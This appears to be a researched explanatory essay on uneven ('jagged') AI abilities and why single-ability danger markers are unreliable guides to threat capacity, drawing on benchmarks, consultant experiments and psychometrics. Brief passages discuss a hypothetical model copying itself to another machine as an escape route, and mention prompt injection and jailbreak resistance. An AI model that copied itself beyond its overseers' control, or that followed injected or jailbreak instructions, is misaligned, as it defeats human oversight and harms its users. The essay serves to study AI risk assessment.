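# Jagged AI Abilities and Why Single Milestones Fail as Danger Signs

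## Danger markers, threat capacity and jagged profiles

GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026, does better than people on mathematics questions about pictures but worse at counting the objects in a picture. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested Astra and five rival models on 55 computer vision benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Astra scored 92.5 on the mathematics questions, compared with 78.7 for people, and 82.7 on counting, compared with 94.0 for people. Any person who can work out the shaded area in a geometry diagram can also count the apples in a bowl, so an examiner would not think to test counting separately.

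Many warnings about AI have the form "when a system can do X, danger is near", where X has been conversation, mathematics, deception, self-copying or writing code. These warnings rely on the *bundling assumption*, the belief that a system with one ability also has the abilities that go with it in people.

A *danger marker* is a single ability whose arrival people take as a sign that AI has become dangerous or soon will. *Threat capacity* is the ability of a system, alone or with the people and tools around it, to carry out a particular harm from start to finish. The definition refers to a particular harm because a system might be able to empty bank accounts but have no means of releasing a pathogen. It requires the system to complete the harm because a system that can accurately describe an attack may still be unable to carry it out. It includes people and tools because the same model can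 fail without them and succeed with them.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tools can improve a model's performance. It uses 85 picture puzzles that nobody can solve at a glance, such as following one rope through a tangle. Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, solved 3.5% of them by looking alone. It solved 50.6% when it could write and run its own image-processing code, taking about 14 minutes per puzzle. Three human participants averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle. Whether the model can follow a line through a picture therefore depends on the set-up. Testers' use of prompting, tools and software to draw out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*.

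### What "jagged" means

A *capability profile* shows a system's level on each of several abilities, without averaging them. Here is part of Astra's profile, from the results of Rasheed and colleagues.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions about images | 86.0 | 45.5 |
| Mathematics questions about images | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
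| Spatial reasoning in flat images | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Identifying cells and tissue under a microscope | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The rows use different scoring methods, so scores can be compared across a row but not down a column. The human scores also come from separate benchmarks that tested different groups of people, so a gap of two or three points means little. The 58-point gap in the last row is large enough to matter. Both medical rows test the reading of medical images, and a doctor who is good at one would seldom be very bad at the other. Astra often locates a cell nucleus correctly but gets its type wrong.

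A scale of school years cannot describe an AI system whose abilities are uneven. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, singled out a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that uses such a scale. The chart labels one OpenAI model a preschooler, the next an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Toner contrasted it with the leading models of 2024, which answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

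Her example now seems out of date, judging by Astra's score on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, but harder tasks of the same kind remained a problem for other models in the summer of 2026. One puzzle type in the set that Zhang and colleagues built requires the solver to list, in order, the curves that a given curve crosses. Six leading models, all older than Astra, scored zero out of five on it, while the human participants scored five out of five. Astra has weak spots too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions that an attentive adult can answer by looking at a photograph or a short video, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why a man has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly and Astra 53.6%. The team classified the failures of all 25 models they tested and attributed only 5% to faulty reasoning. The rest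 came from misreading what the picture showed or missing what it implied.

As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that AI systems could outdo people at some tasks while struggling with others that look basic. He found that high-level reasoning took comparatively little computation, while low-level perception took a great deal. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, begins its history of the subject with this observation, known as *Moravec's paradox*.

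The paradox has weakened, though mostly in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra scored close to the maximum on several simulated robot benchmarks, after studying recorded demonstrations and with up to ten times the usual number of steps. On eight real robot set-ups, Astra was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft materials, precise contact and long sequences of actions. Retrying is also harder outside simulation, because repeated attempts wear a real robot's joints and can break the objects it handles. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

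The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on office work, described in *Navigating the jagged technological frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group and 758 of its consultants. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 after a short course on how to prompt it.

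About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from a list of ideas to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this sort of thing. According to the journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which came out in 2026, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers 32% higher on average. (An earlier account by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, gave 40% for quality.)

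The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interview notes, but details in the notes showed that the answer the spreadsheet suggested was wrong. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. Recommendations from both AI groups scored higher for coherence than those from consultants working alone, even though more of them were wrong.

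Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on different sides of it. The experiment doesn't show how common each kind is, since the team chose and pretested the tasks to fall on one side or the other. It also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the frontier's position in 2023 is only of historical interest. The lasting finding is that experts doing familiar work in their own field could not reliably tell where the model would stop helping.

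Others have since used "jagged" to describe smaller differences in performance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies it to single questions, where a model answers one correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. A good average is therefore not enough for users, who also have to find out where the model is reliable.

People's abilities are uneven too. Plenty of good mathematicians cannot draw. Morris and colleagues therefore take the performance of a whole group of people as the baseline and count a model as jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the group's. A system that beat people by the same margin at everything would score zero on their proposed jaggedness index. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner suggests that jaggedness keeps surprising people because we use ourselves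 as the reference point. We assume that what is hard for us is hard in general, when the difficulty may only be a product of our own evolution.

### What a danger marker can claim

The warning "Once it can do X, we are in trouble" can mean three different things, and people who give it seldom say which they mean. One example of X is self-copying, a model's ability to set up a working copy of itself on another computer.

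1. **Sufficient:** any system that can copy itself is dangerous.
2. **Necessary:** no system is dangerous until it can copy itself.
3. **Early warning:** self-copying tends to arrive before danger does, and early enough for people to act.

A counterexample disproves the first claim. Suppose a model can copy itself when testers give it a suitable machine and a password, but cannot obtain either without the testers' help. The model has the ability to copy itself but no threat capacity for escape.

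The second claim matters mainly because it lets people treat the absence of the ability as proof of safety. A different sort of counterexample refutes it, such as a system that does its damage from the computer where it already runs, or one whose files a person copies for it. Jagged profiles make this inference especially unreliable. A model that cannot count the crossings of two lines may still be able to attack a computer network, since few such attacks require counting crossings in a picture. Jaggedness includes unusual strengths as well as unusual gaps, and Toner told her audience that continued jaggedness was compatible with a disruptive and risky future.

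An early warning is a statistical matter, and single counterexamples do not refute it. The question is how much more often the marker appears when danger is close than when it is not. Write M for the appearance of the marker and D for danger following within, say, two years. Then

odds of D after seeing M = odds of D before × P(M given D) / P(M given not D).

If someone starts at a 10% chance of danger (odds of 1 to 9) and the marker is three times as likely to appear when danger is close, seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. If the marker is equally likely either way, seeing it should not change the estimate. An ability that every new model acquires, harmless or not, is close to that case. A marker must also appear early enough to be useful, and even a perfectly reliable one fails this test if it appears a day before the harm. The warning signs listed by the computer scientist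 Oren Etzioni depend on this kind of timing, so using them requires a view about the order in which abilities arrive. The order in which humans acquire abilities is a poor guide for a system that is better at picture mathematics than at counting, though it is the natural one to assume.

A second ambiguity has probably caused more confusion. Markers of intelligence indicate that general AI is near, while markers of danger indicate that the ability in question lets a system do harm. Mathematics shows the difference. If a model solves very hard problems, someone might reasonably take that as evidence that AI with the full breadth of human ability is close. But hardly any harmful act depends on first proving a theorem, so treating the result as a danger sign requires two further premises, that breadth will follow and that a system with such breadth would be dangerous. Warnings often moved from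 the first kind of marker to the second without stating either premise. Jaggedness casts the most doubt on the premise about breadth because, as Morris and colleagues note, the idea of general AI already assumes high ability across a wide range of tasks.

An AI system can also be dangerous without being evidence that general AI is near. A program that could find security flaws in software and do nothing else, for example, could still do a great deal of damage.

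### From one ability to a harmful act

How much a gap in an AI system's abilities protects people depends on who is trying to do the harm. *Misuse* is harm that people do intentionally with an AI system as a tool, so the system need only supply whatever they lack. *Loss of control* is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, so the system must complete every step itself or get help from people who do not realise what they are helping with.

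With these terms in place, the reasoning behind a typical warning looks like this:

1. The system has shown ability A in a test.
2. In people, A goes together with abilities B, C and D, so the system has B, C and D as well.
3. Anyone with A, B, C and D can carry a certain harmful act through to the end.
4. Therefore the system has the threat capacity for that act.

Each of the first three lines can be false independently of the others. Line 1 may be false because the test measured something narrower than A, or because poor elicitation hid what the model can do. Line 2 is the bundling assumption. Line 3 can be false even for people, since someone with every relevant skill may still lack materials, money or time, or face a competent defender. Even if some of these lines are false, the conclusion may still be true. A system that lacks C entirely may still have the threat capacity, because an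 accomplice supplies C or because the harm can be done without it.

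## Why one ability says much about a person and less about a model

The bundling assumption is a good rule for judging people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well on any one measure tended to do well on each of the others. Spearman explained this pattern by a *general factor*, now usually called g, which contributes to performance on every mental test. Psychologists still argue about what g is, but they have since found the same pattern in many other sets of tests. An employer who gives applicants a vocabulary test therefore learns a little about their arithmetic too.

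One reason is that people's brains share much the same design, so whatever makes one brain work better, such as a good diet in childhood, tends to help with many tasks at once. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this shared architecture as a large reason for the general factor. People also build hard skills on easier ones. A student learns to count, then to add, then to solve equations, so a teacher who sees her differentiate a function can safely assume that she can add fractions. Training a language model imposes no such order, because the text it learns from mixes primary-school sums with research papers.

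The same post imagines a "football quotient", a test with a written part and a physical part. Someone who can answer detailed questions about tactics has probably spent time on a field, so for people a good written score is some evidence of a good physical one. A language model can do well on the written part without having a body. The two scores are linked in people because of how people learn about football, so the link may not hold for a system that learned about it another way.

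Spearman's correlations describe how schoolchildren differ from one another. They don't show that skill in French requires skill in mathematics, and they aren't evidence about other kinds of systems, such as AI models.

### Chess

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. This was reasonable when the only strong chess players were people. A strong human player plans ahead, judges unfamiliar positions and learns from defeats, and someone who can do this at the board can usually do it elsewhere.

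The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spelled out the assumption in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that any chess program that could beat anyone would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It could not talk about poetry or play draughts. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person can examine only a tiny fraction of that number, and so needs judgement to decide which moves are worth considering. Chess skill is a sign of wider intelligence in people largely because they use such judgement to make up for slow calculation, and a machine that calculates quickly needs much less of it.

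The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* that when chess programs reached championship level, people decided that chess had not been a good test. They had a real reason to change their minds, even if doing so can look like moving the goalposts, because they had learned that a program could play championship chess without any of the other abilities that were supposed to come with it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that includes chess programs, calculators and bats among the machines and animals that outdo people in one narrow domain.

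### "AI-complete" problems

Chess might simply have been the wrong ability to test. Some researchers thought that certain other problems required the whole of human intelligence, so a machine that solved any one of them could also do everything else that human intelligence can do. They called these problems *AI-complete*, after "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them.

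Translation was a standard candidate. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel drew attention to the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that boxes do not fit inside writing pens, so "pen" here must mean a playpen. Other sentences depend on other facts, and it is hard to name a fact about the world that no translation could ever depend on.

The analogy fails because nobody has an equivalent of the mathematicians' proof. There is no known way to turn a good translation system into a good driving system. A later candidate was the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Alexander recalls several AI scientists in the 2010s claiming that no machine could solve these puzzles without true understanding. When one of OpenAI's GPT models solved them, some of those scientists suspected that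 the answers were in its training data.

The idea that abilities arrive together was partly right. Language models that translate well can also summarise reports, write software and answer medical questions. But their set of abilities differs from a human translator's. A human translator can also handle soft materials, which still gave GPT-6 Astra trouble on real robots.

### The inference in numbers

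The following example uses invented figures to show how to calculate how much a pass on one test should raise our confidence in a second ability.

Suppose an employer wants people who can plan a long project, and 20% of applicants can. She gives everyone a written test. Of the applicants who can plan, 80% pass, compared with 10% of those who can't. Now suppose she gives the same test to AI models that developers have trained on many similar tests. Again, 20% can plan a long project. Of those, 95% pass, but so do 80% of the models that can't.

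| | 100 people | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Can plan and pass | 16 | 19 |
| Cannot plan and pass | 8 | 64 |
| All who pass | 24 | 83 |
| Share of those who pass that can plan | 67% | 23% |

A pass raises the employer's estimate from 20% to 67% for a person, but only to 23% for a model. Although the models do better on the test, she learns less from a pass by one of them because the ratio between the two pass rates is about 1.2 for models and 8 for people.

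The inference is weak almost entirely because 80% of the non-planning models pass. Training lets them pass without planning, much as fast search let Deep Blue win without judgement. If the employer wrote fresh questions that only 20% of the non-planning models could pass, with the other figures unchanged, a pass would raise her estimate to 54%. So one ability can still be evidence of another in models, but the strength of that evidence depends on how else a system could have passed, which examiners of people seldom have to consider.

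### How people generalise from a model's answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people carry beliefs about a model from one question to another. Survey respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision, so the researchers favoured pairs likely to produce one in later rounds.

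After training on the responses, BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict from the text of two questions whether a respondent would revise. It scored 0.81 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A predictor that used only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60. Respondents also seem more likely to revise after a wrong answer than a right one, since BERT put the average chances at 46% and 32% respectively.

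These habits misled respondents about Llama-2 70B, an open model of the time. It worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but could not tell which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. In each case, respondents who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

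A more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will naturally give it single-variable ones too, and will end up with more wrong answers than a user who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

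To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. Let *b* be the belief that the model will get a question right, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one question is

*y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*),

which the researchers averaged over many questions and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. Someone for whom wrong answers and right ones matter equally (α = 1) will rely on the model when its chance of being right is at least 50%, and someone with α = 99 will insist on 99%. At the 50% level GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% level the order reversed, with Alpaca on 0.392 and GPT-4 last on 0.379.

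The evidence for that reversal is weak. The gap is only 0.013, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the calculation uses BERT's predictions of people's beliefs instead of new human answers. The models are also old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's expectations to change as they get used to AI. No one in the survey judged another human, so it can't show that people apply the same rule to humans and models. Far more data supports the finding that beliefs spread from question to question in a regular way.

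### Definitions without use

Exams rely on the bundling assumption because they use a few dozen questions to test a whole subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains what must be true for this to work. A haiku, for example, is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. An *interpretation* of that concept is a rule that sorts every possible text into haikus and non-haikus. Countless wrong interpretations are possible, but people hold only a few of them. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question will reveal the mistake.

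Mancoridis and colleagues define a *keystone* as a set of questions, as small as possible, that no person with a wrong interpretation of a concept could answer entirely correctly. The guarantee covers only interpretations that people actually hold. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

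In their main experiment, the researchers used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also use the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

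The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 each for producing and editing an example. On the first task, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. The models were actually wrong a little over a quarter of the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It halves all three figures, but according to the paper only the scores on the first task were doubled, so the error rates for producing and editing examples were in fact 40%.

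The post's other main complaint is more serious. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and the experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks were not too hard for people, and give examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make. Measuring the human error rate would have settled the question. They did address the concern that a definition alone is too weak a keystone, by running a simulation that also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. The model's success on ten further questions rose only modestly.

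Human misunderstanding may also be less orderly than the theory needs. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open models on short problems about everyday causes. People and models made similar mistakes when changing one word of a problem changed the correct answer. In one problem about a stove and some soup, both groups tended to miss that the soup gets colder.

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require a comparison with people. They had models produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the output was an example of that concept. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, compared with under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. This kind of inconsistency may therefore have been largely a fault of one generation of models.

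Newer reasoning models still have trouble applying a rule consistently. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave such models puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from a few examples and then apply it to several new cases. The share of puzzles counted as solved fell steadily as the researchers required more correct cases per puzzle, whereas a solver that had grasped the rule would get all or nearly all the cases right.

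### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, whenever they wanted to give a test designed for one group of people to another. They ask whether the test has *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same level of the underlying trait get the same spread of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition. Write X for the test score, ξ for the trait and *g* for the group. The test is invariant for the group if, at every level *y* of the trait,

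F(X | ξ = *y*, *g*) = F(X | ξ = *y*),

where F is the probability distribution of scores. A mathematics exam full of long word problems fails this condition for children who have just started learning English, because they score lower than classmates who are equally good at mathematics. The employer's invented test fails it too, since 10% of the people who can't plan pass it and 80% of the models do.

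Nobody can observe the trait directly, so researchers look at how the answers hang together. They model the answer to question *i* as

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*,

where α*ᵢ* is a baseline, λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait and ε*ᵢ* is noise. If the values of λ*ᵢ* estimated from models' answers differ from those estimated from people's, the questions do not measure the same thing in both. Sühr and colleagues compare the mistake to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

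The evidence against invariance is clearest for personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers lacked the five-trait structure psychologists find in people's answers. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that ticks the same box every time can look like an average person, because the reversed questions pull its total towards the middle of the scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and reached the conclusion in their title. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*,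 tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral attitudes. The scores were moderately consistent, but they concluded that the human tests need adapting before use on models.

The questionnaire format may cause some of these failures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that more human-like structure appeared when researchers gave models detailed scenarios or analysed free-form text instead of asking them to rate abstract statements.

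Ability tests matter more than personality tests for judging danger. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, took questions from American medical licensing exams, the SAT college admission test and Cambridge English exams, with difficulty ratings from real students. They asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students would find each question. The estimates' correlation with the real ratings averaged 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and 0.13 for the medical questions. The researchers also ranked the questions by how hard they were for the models, based on which ones the models got right. This ranking matched the students' even less well, and questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models.

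A weak match is partly to be expected when strong models get almost everything right, because they make too few errors to rank the questions by difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) discusses this problem and cites studies in which models kept much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects. So models and people probably share some of the order, but an examiner can't assume this in a subject where nobody has checked.

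Translating a set of questions can change which ones models find harder. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. On average across the ten languages, 48% of the problems were significantly easier or harder than in English, even after allowing for differences in overall performance. The figure for Swahili was 63%. By contrast, a bilingual child who can do a sum in English can generally do it in her other language.

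Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and build new tests for them. They accept that existing benchmarks can still rank models, although the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Their proposal still allows researchers to use an exam to find out whether a model can answer exam questions, but not to treat the mark as evidence that the model can do everything a person with that mark could do.

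### Abilities that rise together in an unfamiliar order

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, argued against the bundling assumption in a 2023 essay called *There is no IQ for AI*. He wrote that AI has no equivalent of the general factor and that no test measures a single overall level of AI ability. In his view, few people would say outright that AI systems have an IQ, but many reason as if they did. They expect a single level to rise past recognisable thresholds, so that everyone will notice when it gets too high. Alfour pointed out that AI abilities had "always come in the wrong order", with chess and logic first, then art and language. Image generators could produce convincing photographs of people but gave them too many fingers, and chatbots that wrote fluent essays could not count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous".

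Several commenters thought Alfour had gone too far. Larger models with more training data tend to do better at almost everything, so one would expect abilities to correlate across models. One commenter quoted a study in which a single factor accounted for 85% of the differences in performance, though others replied that many of the models in such studies are variants of one another, which inflates the figure. Another objection was that the new abilities in Alfour's example, which surprised researchers as they moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3, had appeared together, as one would expect if there were a general factor. But one critic granted that correlated abilities would not let anyone predict the order in which new ones will appear.

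A formula that Li and colleagues use to estimate difficulty shows why both sides can be right. It gives each model a single ability level θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets the chance of success at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The formula assumes that AI IQ is real, because one number per model, θ, determines its chances on every task. As θ rises, every score rises, and tasks pass the 50% mark in order of their β. That order need not match the order of difficulty for people. If the fingers in a picture have a higher β than the lighting, models will master the lighting first, however strongly the two scores correlate. Developers can estimate β for tasks that existing models have tried, but they have to guess it for a task that no model has yet managed.

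## How uneven model abilities are, and why

Knowing why some tasks are hard for AI models could help predict which abilities will arrive next. Toner offers four explanations. Tasks differ in whether a computer can check the answers, whether the background fits into text, whether somebody is trying to make the model fail, and whether the work is physical. A fifth explanation is that training data cover some subjects much better than others.

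### Five causes

After a language model has learned from text, developers improve it by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. This works best when the program can score attempts easily and correctly, as it can with a sum that has a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. But it may take years to tell whether a business strategy is good, and Toner finds it hard to say what the training signal would be for planning an event.

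Mathematics benefits from automatic checking more than most subjects. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a model can practise proving theorems without a human marker. In September 2026 OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the accompanying paper did not match. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem. If he is right, the fault was in the paper, which a computer could not check.

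AI models show a similar gap in software work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, mostly tests them on programming tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the work's overall quality.

The second cause is training data. ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzle tests in which the solver must work out an unstated rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition based on these tests, concludes that how well a model reasons still depends on whether its training covered the subject. This may be why translating school mathematics problems into Swahili changed which ones were hard for models, since the sums were the same but models are trained on much less Swahili than English. Developers can sometimes supply the missing data themselves. According to Faisal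 (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series. Its makers trained it from scratch, so it can presumably do little else.

Programmers can also paste a whole program into a model's *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages their research centre's finances, using several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some out of date. She also has to know who can approve an exception, and whether to email or phone them. The work doesn't demand exceptional intellect, but nobody could paste what she knows into a context window. METR's tasks avoid this difficulty by including all the necessary information. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take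 a new hire two hours, since someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

Models have made some progress with untidy material. One test asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, where the model first has to decide which figures matter. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once.

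An opponent makes a task harder because he can look for the model's weakest point. A scientist using a model for her own research has no opponent, but a model that reads web pages may encounter a *prompt injection*, text planted there to give it new instructions. A military user faces an enemy with reason to mislead the model. People who aren't hostile can also cause trouble. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office in 2025, employees asked for tungsten cubes, and the model began selling metal objects without checking their cost and lost money on them.

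More capable models are not always better at resisting manipulation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) had worsened in some respects. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse.

Physical work is the last of the five. Toner points out that even within science, some physical work is much easier to automate than the rest. A machine can mix powders or liquids and measure the result's properties. But her husband, a chemist, builds parts that do not quite work and has to find out why. She doubts that a model without decades of such tinkering could give him good advice, even over a video call.

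Robots do better in predictable places. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Stanford's AI Index gives a rate of 12% for household tasks. The two figures come from different robots and different tests, but a production line is more predictable than a kitchen because it presents much the same parts every time.

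It is hard to tell how much each cause matters, because all five favour programming and mathematics. Driving helps a little to separate them, because it is physical work for which companies have a great deal of data, and progress has still been slow.

Another possible explanation is that evolution made people especially good at tasks that mattered to our ancestors, so AI has more trouble matching us on them. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, objects that AI has also caught up with people at recognising faces, producing language and working out what others are thinking, all of which mattered to our ancestors. Evolution may explain the pattern of human abilities, but it has been a poor guide to which tasks will be difficult for AI.

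### The jaggedness index

To say how uneven a model is, one needs a common scale for mathematics, vision and everything else. Morris and colleagues base theirs on how much people differ from one another. For each task, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result is a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. A single enormous lead could swamp the other tasks, so they cut z-scores off at a limit *C*, such as 3:

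*z* = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x* − μ) / σ)).

The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across *N* tasks:

*J* = √( [(*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²] / *N* ), with *n* = *N*,

where *z̄* is the average of the z-scores. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models. The mathematics test is the AIME, a 15-question American contest, and the visual test is ARC-AGI-1.

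| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | 13.20 | 41% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, z-score | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, score | 14.25 | 75% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, z-score | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the distance is about 3.01, so *J* is about 1.50. The newer model has a lower *J* because it improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics. It was better at both, so a fall in *J* does not mean that a model has become safer, or weaker at anything.

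Morris and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The two human baselines also differ, since the mathematics average comes from people the paper treats as experts. Measured against the general public, Gemini 3 Pro's z-score in mathematics would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise its *J* from 0.91 to 1.26. The visual baseline is uncertain as well. *ARC Prize 2025* mentions two people who scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro's 75% looks weak compared with their scores.

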